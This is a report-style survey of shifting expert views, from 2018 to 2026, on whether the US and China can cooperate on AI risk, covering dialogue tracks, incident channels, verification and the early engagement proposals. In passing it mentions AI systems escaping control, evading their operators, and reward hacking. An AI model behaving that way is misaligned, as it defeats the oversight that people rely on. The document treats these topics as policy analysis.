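# Shifting expert judgments on the feasibility of US–China cooperation on AI risk, 2018 to 2026

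## What specialists were judging, and who they were

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI systems. Since about 2018, a small group of people who study China's AI policy have argued over whether the two governments could work together to make those systems less dangerous. AI risk refers to the dangers they have in mind, which are large-scale harm from accident, misuse, military escalation or loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). The two governments held one round of official talks on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024. More than two years passed without another, which Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the pace of the technology. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks.

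The specialists were judging feasibility, meaning whether the two sides could agree on a given form of cooperation and then keep to it. This is separate from whether cooperation is desirable, since an analyst may want a treaty but think it hopeless. "China specialist" here means a researcher, analyst or former official whose work on AI relies on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork in China or direct dealings with Chinese counterparts.

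### Why one country's precautions may fail

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) attributes most global AI advancement to the United States and China together. Rules that bind only one of them therefore leave out a large share of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. That share is enough to cause some of the harms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical system that, if its developers fail to secure it, would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or would escape control and cause damage worldwide. A country that holds back while its rival carelessly builds such a system loses ground and gains little safety.

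The fear of losing ground also affects domestic policy. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both countries retreating from their more ambitious proposals. One American legislator conceded that AI could be very destructive but warned that aggressive regulation would end in "ceding ground to China". The Chinese government backed away from stricter safety proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

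This reasoning fits some dangers better than others. If an American company's model escapes control, American testing could catch the problem whatever Beijing does. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) therefore expects each country to make the most important decisions on its own, out of self-interest. He still sees two uses for engagement. It can make systems safer on both sides, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that crosses borders, and it can give each government some idea of the other's precautions. Without that, leaders will assume the rival has none. People who think a single careless developer anywhere could cause a global disaster will want much more engagement than this.

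### What "cooperation" can mean

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel, "collaboration" when they pursue a goal jointly, and "cooperation" for both. Specialists disagree over finer distinctions than these. Six forms of cooperation come up repeatedly, listed here roughly from easy to hard.

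Talking is the easiest form of cooperation, and it happens on three tracks. Track 1 is talks between governments, such as the dialogue that Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced after the May summit. Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a round in Beijing that August, with Chinese agencies and think tanks on one side and American participants, including the Asia Society, on the other. Track 2 involves only private experts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, and it has had 14 rounds, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

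Exchanging safety methods is harder, because the methods may be useful to a rival. The standard precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. AI safety methods may be harder to share without also revealing how to build dangerous capabilities. Sheehan would like the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator, but he admits that the line between testing for a capability and building it can be fine. His rule of thumb is to compare the gain in safety with the gain in capability, so a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent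 more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

Reporting incidents means telling the other side when something has gone wrong. It is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the chance of miscalculation without requiring trust. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for this, and ABC News (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, carried statements from both confirming it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that nobody had made clear what would count as an incident or what notice each side would owe the other. These omissions are substantive, since Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, include both definitions and notification among the four functions of such a mechanism. Their list, modeled on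 an existing US–China agreement on military encounters at sea, starts with shared definitions of risks and incidents, followed by routine exchange of information, notification procedures, and joint review afterwards.

Parallel domestic measures are precautions that each government imposes on its own developers for its own reasons. China requires companies to register and test models. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers of the most capable models to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Sheehan calls the general approach "AI safety in parallel" and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. This form ranks above a hotline here because it burdens a government's own industry, which matters to a government that thinks it is in a race. It could be ranked lower because in principle it needs no partner.

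Reciprocal promises go further because each side commits itself to the other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but included no way to verify compliance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, counts this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached.

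Verified limits are the hardest form of cooperation to achieve. Verification means checking that the other side keeps a commitment without relying on its word. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. The United States and China have no such agreement. The nearest precedents come from arms control. Under the Open Skies Treaty, member countries allow one another's unarmed aircraft to photograph their territory, using certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and may inspect the plane beforehand. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so even an arrangement with working checks may not last.

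Two specialists can thus agree on every detail and still give opposite answers to "is cooperation feasible?" Sheehan gives both answers, saying yes to dialogue and limited technical exchange but calling binding, enforceable agreements "probably not possible right now."

### Five questions inside "is it feasible?"

This report groups the obstacles that specialists cite under five questions, though the specialists do not generally separate these questions as neatly.

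1. Do Chinese decision-makers share the concern?
2. Is there a counterpart with authority?
3. Can the two governments keep the subject apart from their wider rivalry?
4. Can each side check the other's compliance?
5. Would Washington's politics allow it?

There is plenty of public material on shared concern, but it is hard to interpret. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, draws on speeches by Xi and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, and a list compiled that way cannot show how much the speakers would give up for safety. Research output is another kind of evidence. A column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based research group, that monthly Chinese publication on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between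 June 2025 and April 2026. But scientists write those papers, and the same column describes officials who still need persuading that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back.

Asia Society's analysts describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the skill to test models and the power to make decisions often belong to different people. The American body with the most testing expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, works through voluntary arrangements with companies and has no power to stop a release. In China, several ministries and security agencies have a stake, as does the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), set up in 2025 as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but none of them is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risk. The analysts blame this gap for the end of the Geneva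 channel, which was run by generalist diplomats and White House staff and did not survive the change of American administration. That seems too strong, because a new president with a different view of AI safety would probably have put any channel in doubt, however expert its staff.

Whether AI risk can be kept apart from the rivalry depends partly on what each government wants from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the Geneva talks mainly as one way to help steady the relationship, much like earlier climate dialogues, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If Beijing's view holds, the talks are likely to suffer whenever relations do. China would also like the United States to loosen its export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and could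 offer safety commitments in return. Sheehan would reject such a deal, arguing that a government that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession will not do it well.

Checking compliance is the most technical of the five. Baker and colleagues divide it into confirming that a country's declared uses of large AI computing facilities are what it claims and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. They conclude that states could eventually do both by several independent routes. Methods built into or attached to chips would probably be open to evasion until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start sooner, though how well they would work is unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise lists substantial political will and substantial testing time among the requirements.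 Whether compliance can be checked therefore depends largely on when the checking would take place and who pays for the research.

Washington's politics can change faster than any of this. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance saying that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Trump has said that the main thing in AI is beating China, but he agreed to the incident channel. An analyst who judged the political obstacle permanent in early 2025 would have been wrong about talks within eighteen months, though not necessarily about more demanding cooperation.

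How much each of the five questions matters depends on the form of cooperation. Two governments can talk without any means of verification. A reciprocal promise needs officials with the authority to make it, and a verified limit probably needs a yes to all five.

### The specialists and their institutions

Eight institutions produced much of the writing on the subject, but by no means all of it. At the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied long-term risks to humanity, Jeffrey Ding wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), an early English-language account of China's AI strategy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Elsa Kania's studies of the Chinese military's plans for AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019, translates Chinese policy documents and built AGORA, an archive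 of AI laws and policies whose categories Siddiqui and colleagues adapted for their comparison.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace runs a China AI Initiative, led by Sheehan and Scott Singer, that draws on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) studies China's power more broadly and polls former officials and China experts. Brookings has supplied the American side of the longest-running dialogue described above. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin follows Chinese technology policy from a European perspective and has been under Chinese government sanctions since March 2021. Concordia AI documents safety research and regulation inside China for foreign readers, beginning with a report in 2023.

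These bodies set out to answer different questions. A scholar of the Chinese military will notice different documents from a scholar of Chinese consumer regulation, which may explain some of their disagreement about Beijing's intentions. Some specialists on the Chinese side, including Xiao Qian, write for American readers, usually in favour of dialogue.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of the evidence is argument published in reports, commentaries and papers, written by people who generally want a policy to change. People who think cooperation is hopeless have less reason to write about it, so the literature may overrepresent those who see some opening for it or who think such openings are dangerous enough to warn against.

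The sources are also less independent than their number suggests, so two documents that agree may both reflect one person's reading of China. Siddiqui helped lead both of the 2025 papers on areas for US–China cooperation. Singer co-wrote one and Ding the other. Baker and colleagues, whose subject is verification, cite Sheehan on why Beijing softened its rules.

The group of specialists also changed over the years. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after its university faculty had frozen hiring and declined to renew contracts. By then its offshoot, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become independent, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Several of the bodies now most active on the subject did not exist in 2018. A change of tone between 2019 and 2026 can therefore mean that specialists changed their minds or that different specialists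 were writing.

Specialists' private judgments rarely become public. Participants in Track 2 meetings do not publish everything they know about their counterparts, and some depend on being invited back. Serving officials disclose even less. Most of what is known about how the Geneva negotiators viewed each other's delegations is inferred from short official statements and later recollections.

A survey that asked China specialists the same question about AI cooperation in successive years would help with much of this. None has come to light, though one may exist. There are single surveys of the wider relationship. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, polled 79 former officials and China experts in December 2025, but their reported results include no question on AI. Lin and Ralston (2026) asked American foreign policy experts how threatening they found China, to test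 whether the much-cited Washington consensus on the subject is real. For AI, the closest substitute is to compare the earlier and later views of the few people, including Sheehan and Ding, who have written about it over several years.

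## The case for engagement, 2017 to 2019

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030 drew most of the attention abroad, and Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called it "attention-grabbing". Over the next two and a half years a small number of specialists proposed ways for the United States and China to work together on AI risk, largely in response to alarm over that goal.

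### The plan and the alarm

The State Council wanted China's AI industry to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and hold first place by 2030. It set an output target for each date, starting with 150 billion yuan (about $22.5 billion) for the core industry in 2020. Jeffrey Ding compared this target with a market estimate of 15 billion yuan for 2017 in his study of China's AI strategy, which GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) published in March 2018. On those figures, the government wanted the industry to grow tenfold in three years.

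Under the plan, China would also have its first AI laws, ethical norms and some means of assessing and controlling AI security by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. Ding found no further specifics. The drafters also promised to deepen international cooperation on AI rules and "jointly cope with global challenges", a line Gregory Allen highlighted in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Allen found nothing in the plan about arms races.

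That idea came from American officials and executives. On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the head of Google's parent company, called for a national AI strategy to match China's. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, heard him and was reminded of Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations, as Clark (2017) reported in *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now*. By the end of the month Cohen (2017) had reported Work's warning for CNN in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 article in Foreign Affairs, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding quote Schmidt's forecast that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. They also report that Google results for "AI arms race" rose from fewer than 300 before 2016 to more than 50,000 by late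 2018.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Ding reports that two professors who advised on the State Council's plan called the match a Sputnik moment for Chinese officials. Some analysts also noticed that the plan closely resembled three AI reports from the Obama administration. So each government was partly reacting to the other, which made Ding cautiously hopeful that Washington might be able to influence China's approach by its own example. But he warned that he might be "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Chinese officials would read events as Americans do.

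### How strong was China?

Much of the debate over cooperation in these years was about how China's AI capabilities compared with those of the United States. If China was about to overtake the United States, American restraint looked reckless. Ding tried to measure the gap using industry statistics, his own translations of Chinese policy texts, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions.

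He divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. For each driver, he calculated each country's share of the world total using one or more rough measures. The AI Potential Index is the simple average of the four results, on a scale where 100 would mean that one country controlled all of the world's AI capability.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China (%) | United States (%) |
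|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; financing of companies making reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

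China led only in data. Some people in the industry thought data was the decisive driver, including Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, who expected it to outweigh everything China lacked. Ding tested this claim and found that data would need over four times the weight of each other driver for the two scores to be equal, but his figures imply about 5.2 times. If data has weight *w* and the other drivers each have weight 1, the scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6.

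Ding called the index a first cut and asked readers to focus on relative sizes more than exact numbers, which seems right. Counting phone users is a crude way to measure data, and general semiconductor production is a weak proxy for the chips that train AI systems. The measures also came from different years. China's share of world funding for AI start-ups rose from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, so at least one input was changing very fast. The index could show that China was not ahead in early 2018, but not how long that would last.

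Ding also found that China was not pursuing AI as a single actor. Fifteen offices helped carry out the plan, ministries were competing for control of it, and companies, universities and city governments all had their own aims. Foreigners seeking cooperation therefore had many possible people to talk to, but it was hard to tell which of them could speak for the government.

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding took up the same dispute in a review of *AI Superpowers* (2018), in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States. Lee argued that deep learning was the one great breakthrough, so what remained was turning it into products, at which Chinese entrepreneurs excelled. He also argued that past a certain level of talent, the quantity of data determined who had the better algorithm. The reviewers replied that deep learning had advanced through many small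 and medium-sized innovations, which were still coming, and that this favoured countries strong in basic research. They also argued that data is useful mostly for the kind of problem it came from, so knowing which news stories Chinese consumers like does not help anyone build a better weapon.

The reviewers also thought Lee put too much trust in state spending. Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as a sign of the country's edge in building strategic industries. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung alone spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017. Specialists who favoured talking to China could therefore disagree sharply about how strong it was.

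### Did anyone in China care about safety?

Ding's evidence of shared concern about AI risk was mixed. More than 150 people attended a January 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, which produced a well-known set of principles. Only one attendee, Andrew Ng of Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution, and he had left the company by the time Ding wrote. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had funded 37 AI safety researchers, none of them at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong rather than on the mainland.

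These figures measure only contact with Western-run initiatives. A Chinese scientist might worry about AI but not have been invited to California, or not want to sign a foreign petition about weapons. Ding read the figures as signs of low engagement with Western institutions, which need not mean indifference to AI risk.

He found a livelier discussion inside China. In November 2017, researchers at Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, published a book on AI strategy. One chapter discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Representatives of the Supreme People's Court attended the launch seminar, where participants disagreed publicly. Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, said that people should embrace AI and not worry too much about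 it. Li Guobin, who headed a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to anticipate the legal problems. A wide range of Chinese researchers were also helping to translate an international engineering body's guidelines on ethical design.

The same book complicates the hopeful reading by presenting leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to seize the strategic high ground. Ding thought AI might become the first technology in which China set the international standards. A Huawei director had just won the chair of a new international standards committee on AI, whose first meeting was to be in Beijing. Wanting to write the rules gave Chinese participants a reason to attend such meetings, but they may also have wanted rules that suited their own companies.

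### What Gregory Allen heard

In the second half of 2018, Allen made four trips to China for diplomatic, military and business conferences. He met senior foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research bodies, think tank scholars and company executives. The trips led him to believe that American commentary on China's AI efforts was far from accurate, though he conceded that any generalisation about so large a leadership would oversimplify.

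The most quoted statement in Allen's study comes from Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who was then vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee in China's legislature. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 15 July 2018, she said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed on the threat AI posed to mankind. "We believe that we should cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI," she said, adding that China wanted a leading role in creating the norms. The EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* supports Allen's view that this was a serious theme. Lora Saalman, who sat on three panels about AI at the forum, thought the debate was more than academic because figures such as Fu were chairing it.

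Diplomats and military scholars repeated the point to Allen in private. One official feared that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", since a government may be quicker to attack when it risks machines instead of soldiers. Others worried that machines acting without agreed norms would cause misunderstandings and unintended escalation. In 2018, before the two governments had held any talks on the subject, a senior scholar at a think tank of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) said he supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cyber operations and military robots. But he said this would be very difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily."

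The private remarks are probably more reliable than the public ones, because the speakers had less to gain from them. But the speakers made them to a visiting American from a Washington think tank, who chose which ones to report. Allen noted that Fu was important in advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences.

He gave several reasons for doubt. Most of China's leaders saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and were pursuing it hard. An executive of the arms maker NORINCO predicted at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, in October 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that "there will be no people fighting." Ziyan, a Chinese drone company, had sold the United Arab Emirates a small armed helicopter drone that it advertised as carrying out targeted strikes autonomously.

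Allen was most troubled by China's position at the United Nations. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats there supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but they defined such weapons so narrowly that, in Allen's judgment, the ban would be "both unnecessary and useless." China got good press for supporting restrictions and remained free to develop more autonomous weapons. Allen did not conclude that Chinese officials were lying about their worries. He observed that governments have often lamented arms races while competing hard in them, and an official can sincerely fear where an arms race is heading and still refuse to be the one who stops.

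This seems the best reading of the evidence from 2018, and it means that worry alone predicted little. A case in which Chinese officials gave something up would have been stronger evidence, but neither Ding nor Allen reported one. Allen's recommendations were also about competition. He wanted American policymakers to study China as closely as Chinese officials studied them, and he thought the United States had more influence over its own strength than over China's.

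### Proposals

Zwetsloot and colleagues wanted to stop an exaggerated picture of China from pushing Washington into a Cold War mindset, in which it might field accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. They still supported funding for basic research and measures against illicit technology transfer, and they had no detailed plan for cooperation.

In a 2019 talk to an effective altruism audience, Brian Tse, a policy affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute, complained that people always mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and almost never its calls for international collaboration. He divided AI risk into accidents, misuse and racing, and looked for existing forms of cooperation that could be extended to each.

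On accidents, Tse cited the search company Baidu. In 2018 it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an American-based body in which companies and civil society groups discuss the effects of AI. Baidu gave the safety and reliability of AI systems as a major reason for joining, and the companies were particularly concerned with self-driving cars. Tse wanted Chinese and foreign researchers to meet at safety workshops, test their systems against the same benchmarks and work on common technical standards.

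For misuse he pointed to FIRST, an international network through which organisations share information on computer security incidents. By his count, it had ten American and eight Chinese members. He also thought that AI laboratories in both countries could agree on norms for publishing risky research. OpenAI had just held back its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for impersonation and fake news, but withholding a model does not prevent misuse if another laboratory publishes an equivalent.

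Racing was the hardest of the three. Tse illustrated it with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. By his account, the car detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because its sensitivity made them look bad beside their competitors. Laboratories under pressure from a foreign rival might make a similar choice with much more powerful systems. Tse proposed wider discussion of the Asilomar principles and joint safety research across borders. He also hoped that other leading laboratories would adopt the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and help it, if it came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

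By design, most of these steps needed no treaty, and many needed no government. When the moderator asked about poor relations between the two countries, Tse answered that laboratories, universities and civil society were still willing to work together, and that he was thinking five to twenty years ahead. He expected the incentive to cooperate to grow as the systems became more powerful. But he had set aside industrial espionage, the links between Chinese companies and the military, and civil liberties, saying that each deserved its own discussion, and opponents of cooperation relied on these subjects. His suggestion that laboratories could keep cooperating whatever their governments did was also weaker for China, where, as Allen pointed out, the law obliges technology companies to assist the security services.

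Pascal and Hwang (2019) addressed Washington directly that December in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They argued that nobody could say what "winning" an AI race with China would mean, because machine learning is a set of methods used for everything from recognising objects to composing music. They expected AI to improve existing weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. They mainly proposed official talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command and control, on military uses, and on safety. The idea came from the interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and was also a prominent voice of concern about China's strengths in AI. Pascal and Hwang thought readers had paid too little attention to that part of the report. They also wanted Chinese and American companies and researchers to keep working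 together, and the two governments to discuss standards.

The most careful proposals concerned the armed forces. At the end of 2019 Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania published a CSET policy brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. Imbrie and Kania feared that militaries looking for an advantage would field AI systems that were untested or unreliable, and that such systems would meet one another in ways nobody had foreseen. A short article that followed in January 2020, CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, sets out the measures in order:

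1. Agree on definitions, since Chinese writing on AI safety covered social stability as well as technical reliability.
2. Explain to one another how each side designs and uses military AI, and review one another's published research.
3. Hold Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks on specific technical problems, such as reward hacking (a system finding a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted).
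4. Develop shared methods of testing, and eventually take them into talks between the militaries and into existing dialogues on cyber and nuclear issues.
5. If all this went well, share some safety techniques outright, such as failsafe mechanisms.

Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, adds some of the brief's practical lessons. Diplomats should start with small, concrete problems, use multilateral meetings when bilateral ones stall, and hold Track 2 talks routinely and measure what they achieve. Imbrie and Kania also noted that no single US government office seemed to track such talks, so officials might not know what private experts had already learned from their Chinese counterparts.

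Imbrie and Kania raised the best objection to their own plan. Doubts about reliability are a large part of why AI weapons stay out of service. If American researchers help a rival make its systems safer, the rival may field them sooner, and the systems will work better when it does. Imbrie and Kania said that any collaboration would have to weigh this drawback against the lower risk of accidents.

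That balance depends on how much each military cares about reliability before it deploys a system, a question they left for later research. If the PLA would hold back an unreliable system, help with safety would remove that obstacle to deployment. If it would deploy the system anyway, help would prevent accidents with little downside. Nobody seems to have had good evidence on this for China in 2019. The objection is also stronger for some measures than for others. Agreeing on definitions gives away almost nothing, while a working method for verifying that an autonomous system behaves as intended could be very valuable to the military that receives it.

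These authors proposed talks, standards and the exchange of safety methods. None proposed verified limits on AI development. Tse, much like the PLA scholar, listed among the open problems how to check that a country had not used a given AI technology.

### Would Americans accept it?

Two researchers tested the American side of the question in a survey. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported the results in January 2019, in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries investing billions in surveillance, autonomous weapons and the like. A random part of the sample read nothing more. The rest read one of three short news articles:

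- a nationalist message, in which a senior National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- a message about risk, in which Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war
- a message about common humanity, which gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

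On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was -0.05, so people's views on military investment were almost no help in predicting their views on cooperation. The messages mostly had little effect, except for the warning with the Musk quotation. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent, by Zhang and Dafoe's estimate, and made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The nationalist message did not noticeably increase support for investment.

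Advocates of engagement could find some encouragement in these results, since the public was not demanding a race and did not rule out working with China. But the results are a weak basis for predicting politics. Everyone had read the opening lines about an arms race, so the experiment could not show how that framing affects people who are new to it. The Hawking message gave much the same warning as the Musk message but had no clear effect, so the wording or the speaker may have mattered more than the argument. People can also easily agree that their country should give up "some" advantages when nobody has specified which ones.

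In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on various AI problems. The average answers ranged from 40 percent for preventing surveillance that violates privacy to 48 percent for making AI systems share human values. Respondents tended to rate Chinese AI research more highly than American. Forty-five percent called China's "above average" and 7 percent called it the best in the world. For American research, the figures were 36 and 10 percent. Zhang and Dafoe cited Ding's estimate to correct this impression and worried that an exaggerated view of China would add to tensions. They planned a matching survey of Chinese respondents, which would have been at least as useful.

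### What the hopes rested on

The case for engagement rested partly on repeated statements by Chinese officials and scholars. Fu Ying moderated a session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum in July 2019. That November she sat on a panel in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, two years after Schmidt had warned of Chinese dominance. *Fu Ying's Remarks on Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* describes China's policy as one of broad dialogue, active cooperation and common rules for safe and responsible AI. Tse put more weight on the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, because leading universities and companies had supported the text, which included a reference to avoiding a malicious race. Statements like these made it reasonable to expect that Chinese counterparts would come to a meeting. But they were easy to make, and people outside China could not tell how far the army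 or the party leadership felt bound by them.

The American lead gave advocates a reason for patience. Tse told his audience that China was "nowhere near" the United States in overall AI capability. He said Chinese companies cared more about products than basic research, and their teams typically had two engineers to each research scientist, the reverse of the ratio at Google Brain or Facebook's laboratory. A Tsinghua University report that Allen cites gave a different picture. It described "a race of 'two giants'" and ranked China first in the world for AI papers, patents and venture capital, though it also found weaknesses in hardware, algorithms and top talent. Allen himself expected the gaps to narrow, which would make the argument that Washington could safely talk because it was ahead weaker each year. Tse's claim that shared dangers would grow along with the technology was a stronger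 argument, but it required politicians to act on a forecast.

Open research ties were the most solid of the three foundations because people could count them. More than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors, according to the Tsinghua report. Ding found that Chinese-backed investments in American AI start-ups rose from 19 to 31 between 2016 and 2017, and American-backed investments in Chinese ones from 5 to 20. Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) cited shared data, joint papers and Baidu's place in the Partnership as signs that the two AI sectors were not really separate. On this view, cooperation was already happening, and governments mainly needed to avoid disrupting it.

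Washington could also cut those ties. In 2018 American export restrictions pushed ZTE, a profitable Chinese electronics company, to the edge of bankruptcy. Allen reported that China's leaders concluded that self-reliance was more important than ever. In his talk, Tse already worried that Chinese scientists would not get American visas and that American scientists would become afraid to associate with them. Within about a year of that talk, Washington had put several leading Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and Baidu had left the Partnership.

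## Decoupling and lower expectations, 2019 to 2022

The engagement proposals of 2018 and 2019 relied on ties between American and Chinese companies, universities and officials. Over the next three years the two governments cut many of those ties, a process specialists call decoupling. People who still hoped for cooperation on AI risk had to decide whether the main obstacle was mistrust, which more contact might reduce, or incompatible goals, which contact would do little to change.

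### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that the department reasonably believes are acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or might well do so. Sending them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which took effect on 9 October 2019, added 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. American officials linked all 28 to the mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and for most products they would presume that licences should be refused.

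In *US government adds 28 Chinese entities associated with human rights violations*, Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the bureau had used the list against companies on human rights grounds. Nobody had accused the companies of building unsafe AI, so better safety practices would not have got them off the list. A committee drawn from several departments could add a company by majority vote but had to be unanimous to remove one, so a single department could keep a company listed no matter how well other talks were going.

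The listing also affected people with whom Americans might have discussed AI governance. According to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), an executive of Megvii sat on the seven-member AI governance committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. American universities grew more cautious, although the rule did not forbid anyone to talk to that executive. WorldECR (2019), a trade publication on export controls, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime.

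### Visas, prosecutions and Baidu's exit

In 2019, Brian Tse worried that Chinese scientists would not get American visas. The Trump administration had seriously debated a complete ban on Chinese students in 2018, according to Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. In May 2020, Trump imposed a narrower ban on Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research also serves the armed forces.

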